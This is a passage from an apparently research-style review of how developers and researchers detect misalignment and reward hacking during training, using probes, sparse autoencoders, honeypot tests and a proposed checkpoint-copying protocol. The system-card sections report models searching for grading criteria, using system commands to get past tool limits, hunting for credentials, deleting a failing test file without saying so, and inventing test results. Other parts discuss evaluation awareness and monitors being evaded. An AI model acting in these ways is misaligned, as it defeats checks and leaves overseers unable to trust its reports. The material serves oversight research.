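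Only seven of the runs ended in misalignment. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Stopping there would have prevented the misalignment while preserving most of the task learning. These results come only from behavioural tests, so they are not evidence of an internal signal.

Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the task progress. Stopping early never prevented the misalignment while keeping 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein explain that reckless medical advice is already close to the harmful behaviour that the test measures. Early stopping thus works best when the misalignment is furthest from what the developer wanted to teach.

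The checkpoint described as "before it appeared" was the last one at which the difference from the secure copy was not statistically significant, so the bad behaviour may already have begun at a level too low for the test to detect. Truthfulness sometimes declined earlier. In two runs it fell when the model had learned less than 6% of the task, so stopping training in time to prevent the decline would have meant giving up the task.

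### Why the leads differ

The type of training probably explains part of the gap between a median lead of 0 and a lead of 40 steps. In supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, every bad example demonstrates the behaviour, and the updates change the activations and the answers together. In reinforcement learning, a model may be able to explain a loophole while it still rarely uses it.

The choice of measure also contributes. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor to match current behaviour, whereas Beigi and colleagues measured a capability that hacking requires. A capability should appear before the model uses it regularly.

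The difference in thresholds also lengthens the lead for hacking. Nghiem and colleagues count a checkpoint as dangerous above 6%, but Beigi and colleagues wait for 25% in two evaluations in a row. With the 50% threshold that Deng and colleagues use, the onset would come after step 180, when only about 40% of the programs were hacks, and the lead would exceed 56 steps. With a 6% threshold, the lead would be shorter than 40 steps.

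No one has yet compared the two kinds of training with the same signal, thresholds and spacing. So no one has shown that a developer could have used activations alone, during training, to predict the bad behaviour before it appeared.

### How many alarms would be real?

A monitor's error rates do not show how often its alarms are correct. That also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. If p is their share, then

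share of alarms that are real = p × (1 − FNR) / (p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR)

where FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In the test by Nghiem and colleagues, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the 218 alarms were real (98%). Ordinary fine-tuning should produce far fewer dangerous checkpoints. Suppose the share is one in 1,000 and the error rates stay the same. Among 100,000 checkpoints, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 false alarms. Only 98 of 2,096 alarms are real, or about 5%.

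Such a monitor could still be useful, because the developer would run behavioural tests on 2,096 checkpoints instead of 100,000 and miss only two dangerous ones. But if the developer stopped the run automatically at every alarm, about 19 in 20 stops would be mistaken. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The right value of p is uncertain. It depends on the training data, as the difference between insecure code and medical advice shows, and may also depend on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relation to size across eight open models.

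The false positive rate is uncertain too. The five false positives in the trait-space test all came from runs that later became dangerous, and the monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the number of runs matters more than the number of checkpoints. With only 12 harmless runs, the true share of harmless runs with a false alarm could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show that this share is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 harmless runs with no alarms.

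## What do AI developers look at inside models while training them?

Frontier developers publish some of what they find inside their own checkpoints in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards describe two uses of internal features. The first is to run the same texts through two checkpoints and compare how active each feature is, which shows what training changed. The second is to search the model's transcripts for places where features from a fixed list are unusually active. This shows which transcripts are worth reading, but not how a feature developed. Most of the work Anthropic describes is closer to the second use.

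### Two checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the clearest comparison of checkpoints. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and checked that it reconstructed other checkpoints' activations about as well. It then applied the SAE to an early post-training checkpoint and to the final model, and ranked features by how much their average activation changed on each of several sets of texts.

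One set consisted of "honeypots", invented scenarios in which the model works as an agent and is tempted to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On the honeypots, the feature whose activity increased most was one that responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also had some of the ten largest increases on at least one test of misalignment. Anthropic interprets this as growing **evaluation awareness**, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. For the honeypots, it measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot explain the increase. Feature activity hardly changed on random pretraining documents.

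Anthropic suggests that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that training made this recognition more prominent. If so, training changed how the model used an ability it already had. However, the honeypots closely resembled training scenarios, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that kind of scenario.

Some features became less active, including one for harmful AI characters with a mystical tone. No features for deception or secrecy stood out. But a frozen dictionary can miss new features, and Anthropic calls these experiments far from airtight.

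Anthropic also compared the models' outputs, using a method that exaggerates the difference between two models. For each possible next token, it calculates

amplified score = later model's score + α × (later model's score − earlier model's score)

The parameter α sets how much to amplify the difference between an earlier and a later model. Setting α = 0 gives the later model, and larger values push its behaviour further in the direction it has already changed. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 produced more remarks about being tested, often earlier in the answer.

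### Suppressing evaluation awareness

The final model never misbehaved in 100 honeypots, but it mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them. Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions in its activations to find out whether its good behaviour depended on this awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between its activations on paired prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and the other as real.

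| Test | Remarks on being tested, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions reduced the remarks. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced the remarks less and caused no misaligned actions, so the disturbance alone does not explain the result. This control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because their lengths differed. The samples are also small, so only the largest increases in misaligned actions are clear. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would show no misaligned actions in about one of every 20 runs of 100 prompts.

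Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. Awareness therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement between the two models.

Anthropic then repeated the experiment on an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing almost any of the directions eliminated the remarks, and misaligned actions increased more than in the final model. Anthropic concludes that later training had also improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on evaluation awareness. Another possible explanation is that the same amount of steering left more of the awareness in place in the final model, where the features were more active. The directions may also have rotated between the two checkpoints.

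Anthropic sampled 1,000 unsteered answers from the early checkpoint and looked at those without any remark about testing. The activity of the four features that had grown during training was only slightly better than chance at predicting which of these answers contained misaligned actions.

### Searching transcripts during reinforcement learning

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a larger search of training transcripts. Anthropic chose a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline built contrasting examples of each concept and used them to find matching SAE features. Staff added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

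During post-training, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude models then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. Staff read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

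Anthropic describes three of the episodes it found:

- The model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its task, and eventually found them. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search.
- The model could not complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it used the application finder to run system commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.
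- The model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active.

In the third episode, the model's solution was valid, but the feature's activation revealed a fault in the training environment. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring an implied restriction could generalise to other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used feature activations directly as a reward. This should put much less pressure on the model to hide the signal than training against a probe does.

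The 99th-percentile threshold helps choose which transcripts to read, but exceeding it doesn't establish misbehaviour. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them even when nothing is wrong. With 50 independent features, about 40% of transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Longer transcripts also have more chances to reach a high maximum. If activations shift during training, a fixed threshold can go out of date, as Shire and Kim found with probes.

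### Features with changing effects

Strengthening a feature associated with bad behaviour can make that behaviour less likely. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it had not been given. Steering the model moderately towards a feature for unsafe and risky code made it search less, because it more often refused to continue. Steering it away from the feature also reduced the search, because it pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness. A monitor that flags the feature could therefore be detecting either the risky action or the model's reluctance to take it.

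Anthropic also tried to explain how post-training had changed such behaviour. Compared with the base model, the trained model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but concealed things and took destructive actions slightly less often. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect had no clear relation to how much its activity had grown. In some cases, searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour was more useful. This is direct evidence from a frontier model that feature activity alone is a poor measure of how a disposition develops.

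### Explanations instead of features

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also trained a version of the model to take a single activation as input and describe it in words, and used it to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. In simulated conversations from Anthropic's behavioural tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were unclear. In real coding sessions by staff, 7 of about 2,700 turns showed awareness. If none of those sessions was a test, the false alarm rate was about 0.3%, though it could be higher in real work with higher stakes.

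The tool's explanations can contain made-up details, and they do not always agree with the SAE. In one training episode, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file and did not report the deletion. The explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small to contain one. But the instructions had mentioned a reward, so the explanations may partly reflect the prompt. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior.

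Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. This finding tracks an internal state through training, though not necessarily a single feature.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a lighter check with three probes. Their combined score distinguished fully simulated test conversations from real coding sessions, but it did not distinguish real sessions from tests built from them. The probes also scored real transcripts higher when Sonnet 5 had not written them, so a high score may reflect unfamiliar text as well as evaluation awareness.

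By September, Anthropic was using internal signals later in the process, after behavioural monitoring had flagged a transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes a Claude model that investigates flagged transcripts with a **natural language autoencoder**, another tool that explains activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the same approach in July. All the activations came from one early checkpoint. In one case, the model being trained reported that a new game strategy had won in its test runs, although it had no way to run any. The explanations described the results as invented. The tool can help distinguish a lie from a mistake, but when it is used only on flagged transcripts, it cannot find behaviour that the other monitoring missed or give warning before the behaviour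 appears.

### Outputs and written reasoning

Developers also monitor what their models write, including the reasoning before an answer. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of transcripts from across much of reinforcement learning and had other Claude models summarise them. The summaries showed, for example, that the model increasingly made up missing information to complete a task. Finding this didn't require an SAE because the model openly described the guessing in its reasoning.

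*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes monitoring outputs and written reasoning. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers have also studied internal features, including the persona features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, but they did so in copies they had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic's methods should therefore not be taken as standard practice among developers.

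Text is easier to check than activations because people can read it. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better able to control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These results are a good reason to develop internal signals, but the Institute warns that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

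### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these analyses without its help, because the checkpoints, SAEs and training transcripts are not public. Access to the released model would not be enough, since much of the work on Mythos Preview used earlier versions, whose behaviour may differ from the final model's.

The published episodes show that the search can find real problems, but not how reliably it does so. For the training search, Anthropic does not report how many features it monitored, how many transcripts it screened, or what share of the flagged transcripts contained misbehaviour. Without that share, readers cannot tell how rare the problems are or how many false alarms staff had to sort through. The share of transcripts containing misbehaviour that the search missed is also unknown. Anthropic could estimate it by taking transcripts in which other methods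 had found misbehaviour and counting how many the features had flagged.

For several recent cards, Anthropic has run a limited internal check on the written report by giving a Claude model access to many of its internal discussions and asking whether a near-final draft of the alignment section is fair. For Sonnet 5, the model found no material misrepresentations but named two issues that staff had raised and the draft did not fully reflect. This check can reveal where a report departs from what staff believe. But the reviewer is Anthropic's own model, and it was asked to compare the draft with those discussions, not to check the underlying measurements.

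## Which lessons of lineage tracing apply to training checkpoints?

Researchers who study training often borrow from biology. Wang and colleagues, in their embryology of a small language model, compare token sequences to cells and susceptibilities to gene activity. Stecher and colleagues describe the births, deaths and lineages of features. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the computer scientist Naomi Saphra prefers evolutionary biology as a guide. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* argues that researchers who ignore how a model developed can easily mistake an appealing story for an explanation, though it grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution.

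None of these works adopts the controls that biologists developed after tracing experiments misled them. The pairings of pitfalls and controls below are therefore inferences, although researchers have already used most of the individual controls.

### Where the comparison fails

A cell forms by division and has one parent, whether or not anyone has marked it, but a feature may build on several earlier features or on none, because each training step changes many weights at once. Stecher and colleagues define a feature's lineage as a chain of matches between separately trained dictionaries. Two features match if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens have a correlation of at least 0.5. A different dictionary or cut-off would give different lineages. Biologists can simulate dividing cells and compare a reconstructed tree with the true one, but features have no true tree for such a comparison.

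In other respects, checkpoints are much easier to study than cells. Sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists cannot profile both a cell and its descendants (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding cell fate*). Researchers can read every weight in a checkpoint and then continue training from it as many times as they like.

Researchers can also replay a training run, though not always exactly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that the common software library PyTorch can produce different results even with fixed random seeds. Such differences can grow as training continues. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made pairs of identical image-recognition networks, slightly altered one network in each pair, and trained both. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, but small changes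 made after only 0.5% of training had much less effect.

### Six pitfalls and their controls

| Problem in lineage tracing | Counterpart in training | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The marker also labels other cell types | A probe responds to the topic or style of the new data | A matched harmless run |
| Cells carry the label before the drug that should switch it on | A feature seems new but was already there | The same measurement at step 0 |
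| Unrelated cells acquire the same scar (homoplasy) | Two features with the same meaning formed separately | Closely spaced checkpoints and repeated seeds |
| Sequencing misses a scar (dropout) | The dictionary has no entry for the feature | A second method |
| The label harms the cell | The measurement influences training | A probe kept out of training |
| Fate differs from potency | Default behaviour differs from what steering or brief retraining can bring out | Separate tests of each |

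Lineage tracing can label the wrong cells because some heart muscle cells make c-Kit themselves. Similarly, a probe for harmful intent may respond to any medical text. Researchers can control for this by subtracting the effect of a harmless run with the same topics, format and length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein include this subtraction in their definition of emergent misalignment, because even training on secure code can lower alignment scores.

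Kendiukhov recommends control tasks to check whether a probe's accuracy comes largely from its own ability to learn the labels, which a matched run does not reveal. In one common version, researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it is nearly as accurate as the probe trained on the real labels, the latter's accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

Biologists check whether a label appears too early by leaving out tamoxifen, the drug that is supposed to trigger it. The equivalent check for training checkpoints is to measure a feature's signal before the first update. This matters even in pretraining: about a third of the lasting features that Stecher and colleagues found were already weakly active in the network with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a fully trained model, so a feature that seems new is even more likely to have existed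 beforehand. The test texts should therefore include contexts in which the original model might already use the feature, as well as texts like the new training data.

Researchers also need to know that the test would detect the disposition if it were there. Nadaf checked this before fine-tuning any model by running a published misaligned model through the whole evaluation, and would have stopped there if fewer than 15% of its answers had counted as misaligned. The prostate served the same purpose in the mammary gland research, since the method should find shared stem cells in that tissue and did.

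**Homoplasy**, the appearance of matching scars in unrelated cells, complicates lineage tracing in biology. Similar features are probably the norm even in unrelated language model runs, because the runs learn from the same kind of text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, using nine new random seeds per size, which made ten runs per size with the originals. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, improved at similar points in training in all of the runs.

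Runs with different seeds could serve as a control for feature matching. Suppose 60% of the features at step 10,000 have a match at step 20,000 of the same run, and 45% have a match at step 20,000 of a run with another seed. Features from different runs cannot share a history, so similar data would produce three quarters of the matches within the run even without one. Biologists similarly used pairs of patches in different colours to estimate how many one-colour pairs would arise without a common parent.

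Within a run, features that match in both activity and direction are less likely to match by accident than features that match in activity alone, just as two shared scars are better evidence than one. Direction is less helpful early in training, because feature directions in the Pythia models keep changing well after step 1,000, even where the features' activity has largely settled. Closely spaced checkpoints also help. If one feature fades while a similar one grows elsewhere, the two can look like a single lasting feature when measured only before and after the change.

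It is less clear whether a feature's history matters after training. Stecher and colleagues compared lasting features with less stable ones that were active about as broadly at the end of training. Ablating the lasting features raised the prediction loss more, by 0.90 nats against 0.57 in the smaller model and 0.52 against 0.14 in the larger. But the confidence intervals for the smaller model overlap, and nearly all of its effect came from 19 features without a clear meaning, such as those for broken characters. Ablating the other 32 changed the loss by only 0.001 nats.

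**Dropout.** Zhou and colleagues describe newer systems that label cells with both a fixed barcode and one that keeps changing, or that use two different cutting enzymes. For checkpoints, a difference-of-means probe can supplement the SAE, since it can find a feature that has no dictionary entry. If the SAE misses 20% of relevant features and the probe misses 10%, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 2%. Their errors are probably related, though, because both methods look for directions in the same activations. A behavioural test or a measure based on the weights would be more independent of the SAE.

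A label can harm the cells it marks. Inserting Cre into the *Kit* gene halved the amount of c-Kit in the cells that biologists wanted to observe. Reading a model's activations leaves its weights unchanged, but it becomes risky when the readings affect later training updates. Deng and colleagues warn that including a monitor for hacking in the reward may teach a model to hide its hacks.

A held-out probe reduces this risk if developers keep it out of the loss and the reward and don't use it to filter training data or choose between runs. If they train twenty models and keep the one with the lowest probe score, they have selected for low scores even though no gradient passed through the probe.

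**Fate and potency.** A model's default behaviour corresponds to a cell's fate. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction as the one between fate and potency, stating that "behaviour measures expression, not availability". In a small reasoning model, an internal measure of sensitivity to content reached 93.25, above a limit of 89.5 set in advance to rule out other explanations. At that point, the model answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly. The paper treats this as a single observation and does not use it to determine when the ability formed.

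Schreiber and Goldstein found that two models could look equally safe by default but differ in potency. They stopped training each model on insecure code before misalignment appeared, then tested it with adversarial prompts. The prompts made DeepSeek-V3.1 worse by about as much as they did its copy trained on secure code. Under the same prompts, Qwen3-235B behaved like its fully trained, misaligned version, so stopping early had prevented misalignment by default without removing the potential for it.

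A change in a model's default behaviour does not show that it has lost the potential for the old behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fully suppressed emergent misalignment with 200 harmless examples, but it might still return quickly. Reward hacking, for example, came back within 22 steps after retraining had nearly eliminated it. Tests of this potential need a control, because strong steering or enough harmful data can make almost any model misbehave. Researchers should give the original model the same treatment and compare how much each model needs before it misbehaves.

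### The sister-cell experiment with copies

The most useful idea to take from lineage tracing is probably the comparison of sister cells. Weinreb and colleagues sequenced one sister early and waited to see what the other became. Checkpoints allow a better version, because copies of a checkpoint are identical and researchers can measure one without losing it. They make many copies, continue training each on the same remaining data in a new random order, and count how many develop the disposition:

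share at step t = copies from step t that end with the disposition / all copies from step t

Suppose that a fine-tuning run lasts 200 steps and ends in misalignment. Of 20 copies from step 50, 2 become misaligned, and of 20 copies from step 100, 18 do:

| Copied at | Misaligned at the end | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| Step 100 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |

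The intervals are wide, but if the true shares were equal, fewer than one in a million experiments would show a difference this large. At step 50, misalignment was still unlikely. By step 100, the run was largely committed to misalignment, meaning that the order of the remaining data seldom changed the result.

This also limits what any internal signal could have predicted. The copies are identical at step 50, so even with a perfect reading of the weights, the best possible forecast is a 10% chance of misalignment for each copy. If misaligned answers cross their threshold at step 130, a fairly reliable warning could in principle come 30 steps earlier, at step 100, but not at step 50. Known probes may not be able to provide that warning. If 18 of 20 copies from step 100 become misaligned while the probe gives the same reading as in the matched harmless run, the checkpoint contains something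 the probe does not detect. Weinreb and colleagues reasoned the same way when they found that sister cells shared a fate that the cells' gene activity did not predict.

The result does not show that the outcome of such runs is generally settled by step 100. The copies from step 50 also pass through step 100, where their true probability of ending up misaligned must still average 10%. At most one in nine can therefore be in a state where misalignment is 90% likely. The original run took an unusual path between the two checkpoints, and researchers may have picked it only because they noticed that it had gone wrong. To learn about the training recipe in general, they would have to choose several original runs before knowing how they end, and copy those that stay harmless too.

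Copying is practical for short fine-tuning runs. In the example, the 20 copies from step 50 need 150 steps each, or 3,000 in total, and the 20 from step 100 need 2,000. Together, they take as many steps as 25 full runs. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 reinforcement learning runs on models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, or about 28 hours per run. At that rate, the experiment would take about 700 GPU hours. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side of a share near 50% would take about 96 copies per checkpoint. For the pretraining of a frontier model, even two copies would take a very large amount of compute.

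### Precedents

The basic design comes from image recognition. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network to step k, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders. They then tested the networks that lie on a straight line between the two final sets of weights, W₁ and W₂:

barrier = highest error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α between 0 and 1 − average error of W₁ and W₂

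A network counted as stable if the error barrier between its two copies was below 2 percentage points, meaning that both copies had reached the same low-error region. ResNet-20, a small network, became stable after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after about 20%.

Copies made later in training also have fewer steps left in which to diverge, which alone could explain this result. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training every copy for the full number of steps, regardless of k, and found the same barriers. An experiment on dispositions would need a similar check.

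Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks with no barrier between them can still differ in their internal representations and in their answers to individual examples. They also found that commitment during fine-tuning depends on the starting model. On some tasks, fine-tuned copies of the language models BERT and OLMo diverged more when the original model had been pretrained for longer. A date measured from one base model may therefore not apply to another.

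The closest precedent in language models measures average predictions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, copied small models at several points in training and gave each copy the remaining data in a new order. They compared the disagreement between the copies' predictions with that between fully independent runs. If the copies separate after b of T units of training data, the share of disagreement lost is about

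0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Copying a model halfway through training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and copying it with 10% of training left removes about 82%. The decline is gradual, with no single point at which the outcome becomes fixed. But these figures are averages over ordinary text, and a rare disposition might settle much earlier or later.

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues continued training with LoRA instead of updating all the weights, the copies disagreed two to four times less. If nearly all copies of a LoRA run end the same way, the reason might be that LoRA allows little variation, so researchers should not directly compare commitment dates from LoRA and full fine-tuning.

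The PolyPythias runs differ from the beginning in both starting weights and data order, so comparing them shows how much whole runs vary but not when the differences became fixed. Most runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, yet their answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. Two of the ten 410-million-weight runs were outliers with sudden jumps in the loss, and a researcher who had only one of those two would have drawn the wrong conclusions about the rest.

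The copying experiment requires dispositions that vary between runs, and some undesired ones clearly do. *hacktrace* (2026) lists ten runs of one set-up for training a code-writing model. Seven ended in reward hacking, two collapsed and one stayed honest, but the honest run passed only 8% of the visible tests and none of the full set. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Researchers should therefore report how many copies learned the task, as well as how many misbehaved. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that 3 of their 12 models became misaligned after training on insecure code with one of two seeds but not the other.

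No published experiment seems to have copied a checkpoint many times, changed only the data order, and counted how many copies developed an undesired disposition.

### What has to stay the same

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends saving the position in the training data along with the weights and optimizer state, and keeping every source of randomness the same across copies except the one under study. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) followed this practice with low-precision networks, and also restored the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator. In one setting, ordinary continued training met the paper's standard in one of five seeds, while alternating training between two parts of the network met it in all five. Because both continuations began from the same saved state, the difference must come from how training continued.

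The new data orders must be random. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network learning modular arithmetic reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems when it saw the training examples in one systematic order. When it trained for as long on the same examples in random order, it memorised them but did not generalise. If some copies saw harmful examples first and others saw them last, the experiment would measure the effect of that arrangement instead of how committed the checkpoint was.

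Researchers can also test a cause by changing the data. In *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026), copies of one trained model continued training with new examples, the same number of duplicates, or no additions. To test whether a batch between steps 50 and 100 tipped a run towards misalignment, researchers could train half of the copies on that batch and half on a similar but harmless one.

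### A protocol for one fine-tuning run

The following procedure combines these controls for a run of 200 steps. The numbers are suggestions and would change with the budget.

1. Write down the disposition, the behavioural test, the internal signals and all thresholds before training. Run the test on a model known to have the disposition, and stop if it fails to detect it.
2. Prepare a harmless version of the training data with the same prompts, format and length. Set aside one probe that will not influence any training decision.
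3. Measure behaviour and all signals at step 0, on ordinary text as well as text like the training data.
4. Train three seeds on the real data and three on the harmless version. Save the full training state every 5 or 10 steps, and restart once from a saved state to see how closely the run repeats.
5. At every checkpoint, run the same texts through the model. Compare a frozen probe with a refitted one, and use a dictionary as a second method.
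6. Subtract the harmless runs from the real ones. Match features between seeds to estimate how many matches arise without a shared history.
7. At three or four checkpoints, test potency with adversarial prompts, steering and brief retraining. Give the step-0 model the same treatment.
8. Choose one run that developed the disposition and, if there is one, a run on the same data that did not. Make 20 copies of each at two checkpoints, reshuffle the remaining data at random, and train every copy to the end.
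9. If the shares at the two checkpoints differ clearly, repeat the copying halfway between them. Then check whether any signal in that interval distinguishes the copies that later misbehave from those that do not.

Steps 4 and 8 use most of the compute. Step 4 takes 6 full runs, and step 8 takes the equivalent of up to 50 more if the copies start at training steps 50 and 100. A team without enough compute for the copies can still carry out the first seven steps, but it will not learn when the outcome became hard to change.
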